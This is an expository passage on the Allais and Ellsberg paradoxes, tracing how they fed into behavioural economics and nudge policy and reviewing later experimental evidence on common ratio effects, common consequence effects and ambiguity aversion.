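The line that does run through the paradoxes to behavioural economics started in psychology. In the 1960s, at the University of Michigan, Edwards, who had dismissed Allais's questionnaire, studied how people revise their opinions. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the odds are

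$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{8-4} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of about 97 per cent. Most people say between 70 and 80 per cent. Edwards concluded that they move in the right direction but not far enough.

Tversky took his doctorate at Michigan, and from 1971 he and Kahneman reported larger failures. In their first joint article, they showed that even research psychologists trust small samples too much. They asked colleagues to imagine a barely significant result from 20 subjects, and to estimate the chance that 10 more subjects would give a significant result on their own. The typical estimate was 85 per cent, but the right answer is slightly under one half.

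In a 1973 article that Simon cited in his Nobel lecture, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men drawn from a pool of engineers and lawyers. They told one group that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. For any given description, the odds that the man is an engineer should be $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4, times higher in the first case, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. When a description contained no useful information, both groups put the chance at one half, though people who received no description used the stated proportions correctly.

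These studies did not draw on Allais or Ellsberg, but they too posed short problems that anyone can answer and found that the answers broke a rule. An answer about the engineers can be shown to be wrong by drawing many names from the group and counting the engineers, whereas no such check exists for a preference for A and D. The research on judgement made it easier to believe, as Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979, that people would also want to correct their departures from expected utility, but it was not evidence about independence.

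### Evidence and method

The paradoxes were used most directly as evidence in the 1979 article on prospect theory, whose decision weights had to fit Allais's two patterns. Ellsberg's urns played almost no part in the theory until the 1992 version. Allais's paradox contributed to only one branch of behavioural economics, the theory of choice under risk. Prospect theory's value function, which weights losses more heavily than gains, came from other problems.

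Richard Thaler, an American economist, used that value function in 1980 to explain how consumers depart from economic theory even when nothing is uncertain. One of his cases is a man who bought wine for about $5 a bottle and later refused to sell it for $100, although he had never paid more than $35 for a bottle. Thaler's explanation was that the man saw giving up the wine as a loss. From 1987 he collected such cases in a regular journal column called "Anomalies". The cases involve no lotteries, but Thaler used them much as Allais had used his lotteries, to show that sensible people give conflicting answers where the theory requires them to agree.

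Savage's story of the car radio was one model for a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68 per cent said yes, but when it cost $125, 29 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman used the problem to show that the description of a choice can change what people choose, whereas Savage had told his story to illustrate an error.

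### Old and new behavioural economics

In 2004, the historian of economics Esther-Mirjam Sent proposed distinguishing "old" behavioural economics from "new". The old one includes Simon, the consumer psychologist George Katona and others who wanted to reform economics in various ways. The new one is the programme of Kahneman, Tversky and their followers. According to the summary of her argument in *One Sentence at a Time* (Delcey, Goutsmedt and Truc, 2025), the new version succeeded partly because it was less radical and partly because it arrived when economic theory was facing several other challenges. The new version kept expected utility as the standard and described departures from it, while Simon wanted economists to study how people and firms actually reach decisions.

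Economists adopted the phrase "bounded rationality", though often for their own purposes. *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (Sent 2005) cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who encouraged colleagues to model bounded rationality because it yields solutions they want but can't get from fully rational players. For instance, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating the other. Two perfectly rational players who know they will play exactly 100 rounds should cheat in every one, but players with too little memory to count the rounds can cooperate. In such models, theorists treat these limits as one more assumption in their calculations.

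Delcey and colleagues tried to measure these influences in nearly 290,000 English-language economics articles published between 1900 and 2009, with citation counts that extend somewhat past 2009. "Bounded rationality" became a common expression only in the 1990s, some forty years after Simon's 1955 article. At their peaks, Simon's article and Allais's 1953 article were each cited by no more than 0.2 per cent of economics articles, while Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article passed 1 per cent in the late 2010s. It had overtaken Simon's article in yearly citations by 1980 and passed that article's peak by 1985.

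Delcey and colleagues also grouped articles that cite the same works. Small groups formed around Simon's ideas in the 1960s and 1970s and soon broke up. A group around Kahneman and Tversky appeared by the early 1980s and then divided into several lasting ones. By the 2000s three behavioural groups made up about 30 per cent of the research on rationality.

Citations to Simon and Allais also rose as the new field grew. This fits Heukelom's thesis that behavioural economists rediscovered the Allais paradox as an important precursor a few decades after it appeared. He argues that they could do so because, like Allais, they had come to treat the axioms of rational choice as factual claims. "Rediscovered" is too strong for specialists, who had been running experiments on the paradox since the 1960s. It is fairer for economists at large, who cited Allais most around his 1988 Nobel Prize or later.

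If Mongin is right that Allais was arguing about how a rational person chooses, behavioural economists honoured him for proving something he thought everyone already accepted. Delcey and colleagues consider whether the rising citations mean that behavioural economists revived the older work, recast it to suit their own purposes, or provoked critics into citing Simon against them. They tentatively favour recasting and give Mongin's account of Allais as an example. Citation counts are weak evidence for this because they don't record why an author cites a work. Delcey and colleagues also didn't plot citations of Ellsberg's article, so their figures don't show whether its reception followed the same course.

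Simon probably appears in the common story partly because Kahneman titled his 2002 Nobel lecture "Maps of Bounded Rationality", which suggests a continuous tradition. The economist Peter Earl complained in 2022 that Kahneman and Thaler had instead let readers think the subject began around 1979. Both impressions are misleading, because Simon had started a separate programme that few economists continued.

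### From Savage's error to nudges

In the 2000s economists began to base policy on Savage's idea that a choice can be an error by the chooser's own standards. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that governments and firms should arrange choices so that people tend to choose what makes them better off "as judged by themselves", without removing any option. A cafeteria might put fruit where customers see it before the cake, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

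To apply that test, a planner has to know what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein described bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists call the choices a person would make under those conditions her latent or true preferences. Simon had considered this the wrong standard for people with limited minds. He distinguished how a person should behave given those limits from how she would look from "the mountain-top of a more complete model".

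Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that behavioural economists assume people have true preferences. According to Dietrich and colleagues, behavioural economists seem to presuppose that error-free reasoning would lead each person to preferences that fit the axioms, but the theory of rational choice contains no account of reasoning. Suppose a customer in the cafeteria wants whichever dessert she sees first. Even with perfect attention, full knowledge of nutrition and complete self-control, she may still find the cake more tempting when it is in front, because none of these improvements makes her preference independent of the display.

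An inconsistency also does not show which choice to correct. Dietrich and colleagues imagine someone who picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. Even if everyone agrees that at least one choice is wrong, a planner can't tell which without finding a specific mistake in how the person made one of the choices. Likewise, in Allais's problem, a planner who wants to help someone who chose A and D could steer her towards C, assuming she is cautious, or towards B, assuming she is bold. Savage settled on the cautious pair, A and C, while Ellsberg in most moods leaned towards the bold pair, B and D.

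B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without guessing at their hidden preferences. They use people's actual choices as the guide, but discard any made when the person misunderstood the options. This works well for an employee who never joined a pension plan because she did not know that her employer would add to her savings. A planner can say she was mistaken about the facts without a theory of her true preferences. The method does not help with Allais's lotteries. Their prizes and odds are clearly stated, so neither choice is discarded, and the two still conflict. The objection of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden therefore applies most strongly to policies that infer a mistake from inconsistency alone.

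Ellsberg's deliberate violators are the hardest case for such policies. They don't believe they have made an error, so under Thaler and Sunstein's test a planner has no reason to steer them. But careless violators give the same answers, and the survey or market data behind a policy rarely show whether a violation was deliberate.

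## How well has the evidence held up?

Experimenters have collected more than 23,000 pairs of answers to Allais-type problems. The patterns Allais described still appear when the prizes and odds resemble his, but they shrink with small stakes and sometimes reverse with other odds. Ellsberg's pattern is also common for bets with moderate odds, but weakens or reverses for other bets. Researchers disagree most about the causes. Some economists attribute much of the Allais evidence to random error or to the difficulty of the problems.

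### How often the Allais patterns appear

Two reviews cover most of the experiments. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed experiments on the common consequence effect, and Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, did the same for the common ratio effect. They used individual answers instead of averaging published statistics, and counted a design as showing the usual effect if the people who chose A with D outnumbered those who chose B with C by more than chance would explain. They counted it as reversed if the imbalance ran the other way.

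| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of answers | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Usual effect | 38 (47%) | 85 (59%) |
| No clear effect | 27 (33%) | 43 (30%) |
| Reversed effect | 16 (20%) | 15 (10%) |

The usual effect is the most frequent result for both problems, but fewer than half of the common consequence designs show it. These proportions depend on which designs experimenters chose, and many copied the famous numbers.

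The size of the effect varies even more. The table below lists some of the common consequence experiments from the manuscript of the 2022 review, with prizes in 2010 dollars.

| Experiment | People | Top prize | A with D | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk (1989), usual wording | 236 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk (1989), gambles in stages | 212 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 11% | 17% |
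| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public | 401 | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 34% | 15% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public | 524 | $28, real | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), students | 74 | $28, real | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues (2016) | 155 | $23, real | 3% | 56% |

Among Huck and Müller's students playing for real money, five chose A with D and one chose B with C. This difference is just enough to count as the usual effect, although 92 per cent of the group made choices consistent with expected utility. Blavatskyy and colleagues argue that other writers could cite such a result as further confirmation of the paradox, even though it shows that expected utility works for nine people in ten. The percentages Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 are inconsistent, because they imply that minus three people chose B with C.

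### What removes or reverses them

Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a design changes the share of people who choose A with D, holding the other features fixed. For the common consequence effect, they estimate that describing the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raises that share by about 14 percentage points. Multiplying hypothetical prizes by ten raises it by about four points. The share is also higher when the middle prize is closer to the top prize.

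Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the plain wording adds 21 points to the common ratio effect. The strongest influence is the factor by which the experimenter scales down the chances. Cutting it from the typical 0.25 to 0.01 adds about 13 points.

The effect of real money is less clear. In the common consequence data, A with D is about three times as common as B with C when the prizes are hypothetical, but slightly less common when they are real. However, experimenters can't pay subjects millions, so real prizes are nearly always small, and many of the real-money experiments also used odds unlike Allais's. After adjusting for these differences, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that real money lowered the share choosing A with D by about ten percentage points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect.

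The odds matter because they determine how the risky option divides the probability it takes from the middle prize between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's problem, moving from A to B adds ten percentage points to the chance of the top prize for each point it adds to the chance of nothing. In the reversed designs, the split is usually close to even. In the last experiment in the table, the middle prize was about two fifths of the top one. Subjects first chose between the middle prize for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of the top prize, a 55 per cent chance of the middle prize and a 25 per cent chance of nothing. They then chose between a 45 per cent chance of the middle prize and a 20 per cent chance of the top prize. More than half chose the lottery first and the safer option second.

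One explanation is that the winning chances in Allais's C and D look almost alike, which favours the larger prize. But chances of 20 per cent and 45 per cent are easy to tell apart.

The reversed pattern does not rescue expected utility, which rules out B with C too. It also conflicts with the theories of the 1980s and 1990s. On the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, chances of 20, 45 and 75 per cent have weights of 0.261, 0.395 and 0.568. Taking the gamble in the first problem requires

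$$0.261\,v(\text{top}) > (1-0.568+0.261)\,v(\text{middle}),$$

so the top prize must be worth more than 2.6 times the middle one. Taking the safer option in the second problem requires $0.395\,v(\text{middle}) > 0.261\,v(\text{top})$, so the top prize must be worth less than about 1.5 times the middle one. No value function satisfies both conditions.

### Words, pictures and repeated play

Conlisk's two versions in the table had the same prizes and overall odds, but the share choosing A with D fell from 44 to 11 per cent when he presented the gambles in stages. This resembles the isolation effect. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports that another change of layout, splitting a prize into separate entries, removes the paradox. A certain million appears, for example, as an 89 per cent, a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of a million. Savage's table of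 numbered tickets splits prizes in the same way.

Congiu and Moscati (2026), in *Framing Allais*, showed 595 people online the probabilities as fractions, as pie charts or as a grid of coloured balls. They had expected the pictures to change how many people chose A with D, but the share was virtually the same in all three groups. This counts against the idea that people choose A with D because they can't grasp numerical probabilities. Savage's table does change choices, which may be because it also shows which part the two options have in common, while a pie chart only makes the size of a chance easier to see.

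The results also depend on how people express their preferences. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* compares choices between two lotteries with rankings of several, and concludes that pairwise choice may produce much of the common ratio effect. People who ranked lotteries still departed from expected utility in other ways.

Earlier researchers had found that the common ratio effect disappears when people know that a gamble will be played many times, so that wins and losses average out. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (2016), DeKay, Schley and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 2,391 people. Repeated play reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

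### How random error can imitate the effect

Choosing at random can't lead people to pair A with D more often than B with C, but a subtler kind of error can, as Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues centred their criticism on this point in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024).

Take the common ratio problems from 1979 and a person whose underlying preferences obey expected utility. Let 4,000 have a utility of 1 for her, 3,000 a utility of 0.9 and nothing a utility of 0. Each time she looks at an option, she misjudges its expected utility by a random amount, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. If the safer option is really better by a gap of $d$, up to 0.2, she chooses it with probability

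$$1-\frac{(0.2-d)^2}{0.08}.$$

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Gap | Chance of choosing the safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 87.5% |
| Chances divided by four | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 61.7% |

Dividing the chances by four also divides the gap by four, but her errors stay the same size, so she chooses against her true preference more often. If her errors in the two problems are independent, she shows the common ratio pattern about 33 per cent of the time and its reverse about 8 per cent of the time. An experimenter would see about four violations in the expected direction for each one in the other, even though she has no special liking for certainty.

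McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for amounts of money instead of choices. In one task, a person states the certain sum that she finds as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In the other, she states the sum for which a 25 per cent chance is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two sums are the same. Errors affect both answers, but under common assumptions they do not push one systematically above the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, which showed how noise can produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference.

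### The reply

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, accept that such noise biases the usual comparison, but they question whether it is a good model of someone who obeys expected utility. If a person makes a separate error in evaluating each lottery, she will sometimes choose a dominated one. They prefer a model in which her utility for money fluctuates. On a day when 3,000 is worth 0.85 to her, she takes the safer option in both problems, and when it is worth 0.75, she takes the riskier option in both. The share choosing the safer option should then be the same in both problems, so any systematic difference is evidence against expected utility.

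Echenique and Tserenjigmid also propose a stricter test that works for either kind of noise. They count a common ratio effect only if a majority chooses the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. In the worked example, error lowered the share choosing the safer option from 87.5 to 61.7 per cent, but it could never push that share below half, because the safer option is still better for her. Kahneman and Tversky's result easily passes the test, with 80 per cent choosing the safer option in the first problem and 35 per cent in the second. Of the 143 designs collected by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 41 per cent show the effect by this standard and 7 per cent show its reverse. In McGranaghan's own paired choices, each occurs in 10 per cent of cases.

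Errors could still explain the 1979 result if they were lopsided enough. Suppose seven people in ten prefer the safer option in both problems, but in the second they pick it only half the time. The other three prefer the riskier option in both problems, but in the first they pick the safer one by mistake a third of the time. Then 80 per cent choose the safer option in the first problem and 35 per cent in the second, although nobody's preference changes between the problems. But this explanation requires errors to favour the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second, and a theory that allows any such errors hardly excludes anything. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of people who follow prospect theory, a test that allows for this much noise rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while their majority test rejected it in 9,727.

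An example illustrates their criticism of the money valuations. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the sum, and she names the sum she finds as good as an 80 per cent chance of 100. The chance has an expected utility of 8, so the right answer is 64. If error shifts that utility by 1 in either direction, she answers 49 or 81, an average of 65. Now the experimenter divides both chances by four, so that she compares a 25 per cent chance of her sum with a 20 per cent chance of 100. The right answer is still 64, but the same error now shifts the utility of her sum by 4, and she answers 16 or 144, an average of 80. The averages differ although her tastes obey expected utility. In this example the bias creates a common ratio effect, so it can't be the reason McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable errors and curvature of the utility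 function, a person who follows expected utility could produce any pair of averages.

Other evidence suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) tested models that add random error to a theory containing the independence axiom, and found that they could not explain most individuals' departures from the axiom. Prospect theory did not fit all their data either, and they thought similarity between the options might explain more.

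### Looking beyond the famous numbers

The choice of prizes and odds matters to both sides of this dispute. Echenique and Tserenjigmid worked out how one imaginary person who follows prospect theory would answer 3,645 common ratio problems with different numbers. She showed the effect in only 383 of them, about one in ten. In the rest, one option was usually so much better that no plausible weighting could reverse her preference. An experimenter who picks numbers at random should expect to find the effect rarely, even among people who have the underlying preference.

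McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, searched a much wider range than earlier experimenters. They recruited 2,102 people online and used 20 combinations of odds. Each combination produced three linked problems, such as these:

1. $27 for certain, or a 90 per cent chance of $35;
2. $27 for certain, or a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of $27, a 9 per cent chance of $35 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
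3. a 10 per cent chance of $27, or a 9 per cent chance of $35.

Problems 1 and 3 test the common ratio effect, and problems 2 and 3 test the common consequence effect. The lottery in problem 2 gives a 90% chance of the certain option from problem 1 and a 10% chance of the gamble. Someone who obeys expected utility must choose the safer option in all three problems or the riskier one in all three.

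Near the classic numbers, people showed both of Allais's effects. Over much of the remaining range, they showed a modest common ratio effect, a strong reversal of the common consequence effect and a preference for the mixture. The common ratio effect grew as the scaling factor fell, and vanished at the two largest factors tested. The common consequence effect reversed when the gamble in problem 1 had a low chance of winning.

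Leading alternatives to expected utility do not allow this combination. Most imply that both of Allais's effects hold whatever the odds. McGranaghan and colleagues propose that people weigh the chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. They developed this idea after seeing the data, so it still needs a test on new problems. People also differed widely around the averages. The most frequent combination of effects accounted for only 15 per cent of observations, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in answers reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

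### Certainty, or fear of getting nothing?

If Allais's choices express a preference, it may be for avoiding a zero payoff rather than for certainty. Lottery A guarantees a fixed sum, but it is also the only one of the four lotteries that can't leave the chooser with nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) separated the two explanations in laboratory experiments and found support for an aversion to receiving nothing, but weak to nonexistent evidence for a certainty effect. Both explanations fit Allais's idea that a prudent person wants security, but they predict different choices when the worst prize is a small sum instead of zero.

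### The argument over complexity

The economist Ryan Oprea proposed a more radical explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He asked people to value lotteries described as sets of 100 boxes containing money, where the lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random. He also asked them to value what he called mirrors, which show the same boxes but pay their average content for certain. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of $25, while the mirror pays $2.50. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a mirror. Yet people overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries, and the people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting is a mistake people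 make when a valuation is hard to work out.

Oprea did not test Allais's own pairs, but his argument can be applied to them. The mirror of lottery A pays 100 million francs and the mirror of B pays 139 million, because B's hundred boxes include ten with 500 million and 89 with 100 million. The mirrors of C and D pay 11 million and 50 million. Anyone who wants more money should choose the mirrors of B and D. If people chose A and D from the mirrors as often as from the lotteries, the usual answers would be evidence that people simplify hard problems, for instance by choosing a sum they can read at a glance over one they have to compute, rather than evidence that they value security.

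If the Allais choices came from confusion, expected utility would still be false as a description of behaviour, but the decision weights of prospect theory would measure that confusion instead of taste. The paradox would also be much closer to Simon's bounded rationality, since a calculator could change people's answers. Savage's claim that he had corrected an error would be more plausible as an account of ordinary subjects. Allais's case would suffer less if it rested on people who understand every probability and still want the guarantee.

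In a 2025 comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu pointed out that about three quarters of Oprea's participants had made at least one error on the questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Those who made none typically valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this reading, many people had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, so the similarity between the two sets of answers is weak evidence of how people respond to risk.

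A defender of the complexity explanation can reply that people who misread instructions are also likely to misread lotteries, so excluding them removes the behaviour that needs explaining. That is a fair point about the typical subject, but it does not explain why people who understood both tasks treated them differently. Their answers are the better evidence that risk preferences exist.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of deciding that a risky choice is a mistake: finding a specific misunderstanding, asking people how confident they are, and showing that the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly wrong. Oprea's argument is of the third type. In the paper's experiments, the three methods identified different choices as mistaken and had conflicting implications for people's real attitudes to risk, so a resemblance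 between lotteries and mirrors can't by itself establish which choices are errors.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

The evidence on Ellsberg's choices has followed a similar course. In a representative survey published in 2016 as *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and colleagues asked more than 3,000 Americans a version of the two-urn question. About 52 per cent were averse to ambiguity, 38 per cent sought it and 10 per cent were neutral. Ellsberg's cautious majority thus also appears in the general population, but it is narrow, and the minority he insisted existed is large.

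Whether most people avoid ambiguity depends on the odds and on whether they stand to gain or lose. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann tested more than 500 people for *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018). They found the usual aversion to ambiguity when people had a moderate chance of a gain. When the chances were small or the bets involved losses, most people were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option.

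Olivier L'Haridon, Ferdinand Vieider and colleagues studied nearly 3,000 students in 30 countries in *Off the Charts* (2018). They found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country and much weaker aversion for losses. A few economic characteristics explained much of the difference between countries, but the far larger differences between individuals remained mostly unexplained.

People who usually avoid unknown odds may prefer them when the chance of winning is small, because the true odds could be much better than the estimate but not much worse. The decision rule in Ellsberg's thesis already implies this. Suppose a person has a confidence of one half in her best estimate and an optimism of 0.4, winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and the unknown urn might hold any mixture. If she estimates a 50% chance of winning, the rule values the unknown urn at 0.45, so she prefers a known 50%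 chance. If she estimates a 10% chance, it values the urn at 0.25, so she prefers the urn to a known 10% chance.

| Bet on one colour | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 0.5 | $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.45$ |
| Ten colours | 0.1 | $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.25$ |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule can't explain why someone who avoids the unknown urn when it holds two colours would prefer it when it holds ten, because the rule never gives any weight to good possibilities. Ellsberg's rule has difficulty with losses. If the same person stands to lose instead of win in the two-colour case, the rule scores the known urn at −0.5 and the unknown one at −0.55, so it predicts that she will still avoid the unknown urn. To match what many people do, the rule must assume a higher degree of optimism for losses than for gains.

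The effect is also larger when people compare the two urns. Fox and Tversky asked one group to price bets on both urns, and the group offered about $24 for the known urn and $15 for the unknown one. Other people priced a bet on only one urn and offered about $18, whichever urn it was. Chow and Sarin ran similar tests in 2001 and found that the gap shrinks without comparison but does not disappear.

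### Unknown odds and two-stage lotteries

Yoram Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked whether people dislike missing information or dislike gambles that unfold in stages. He used four boxes of ten balls, each ball red or black:

1. five red and five black;
2. an unknown mixture;
3. a mixture decided by a draw that makes every number of red balls from 0 to 10 equally likely;
4. either all red or all black, with equal chances.

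Halevy's 104 main subjects chose a colour for each box and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. Boxes 1, 3 and 4 all give a known chance of exactly one half, though boxes 3 and 4 do so in stages. Anyone who reduces compound lotteries should price these three equally. Halevy found that the people who did so were nearly always the same people who priced box 2, whose odds were unknown, like box 1. Those who disliked box 2 generally also priced boxes 3 and 4 differently from box 1.

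One interpretation is that people treat an unknown urn as a two-stage gamble, in which some process first decides the contents, and do not multiply out the stages. Ellsberg's choices might then result less from poor information than from the same failure to combine stages that complicates the Allais evidence. But people may equally find two-stage lotteries hard to assess and so treat known odds as if they were vague. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found the same association in 2015, but it was much weaker, so attitudes to unknown odds and to two-stage lotteries are probably not identical.

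The two paradoxes appear to be distinct phenomena, although both are linked to the reduction of compound lotteries. *Is it All Connected?* examines which of a wide range of departures from standard theory occur together in the same people. It finds that attitudes to uncertainty and to compound lotteries fall into one group, and the common ratio and common consequence effects fall into another.
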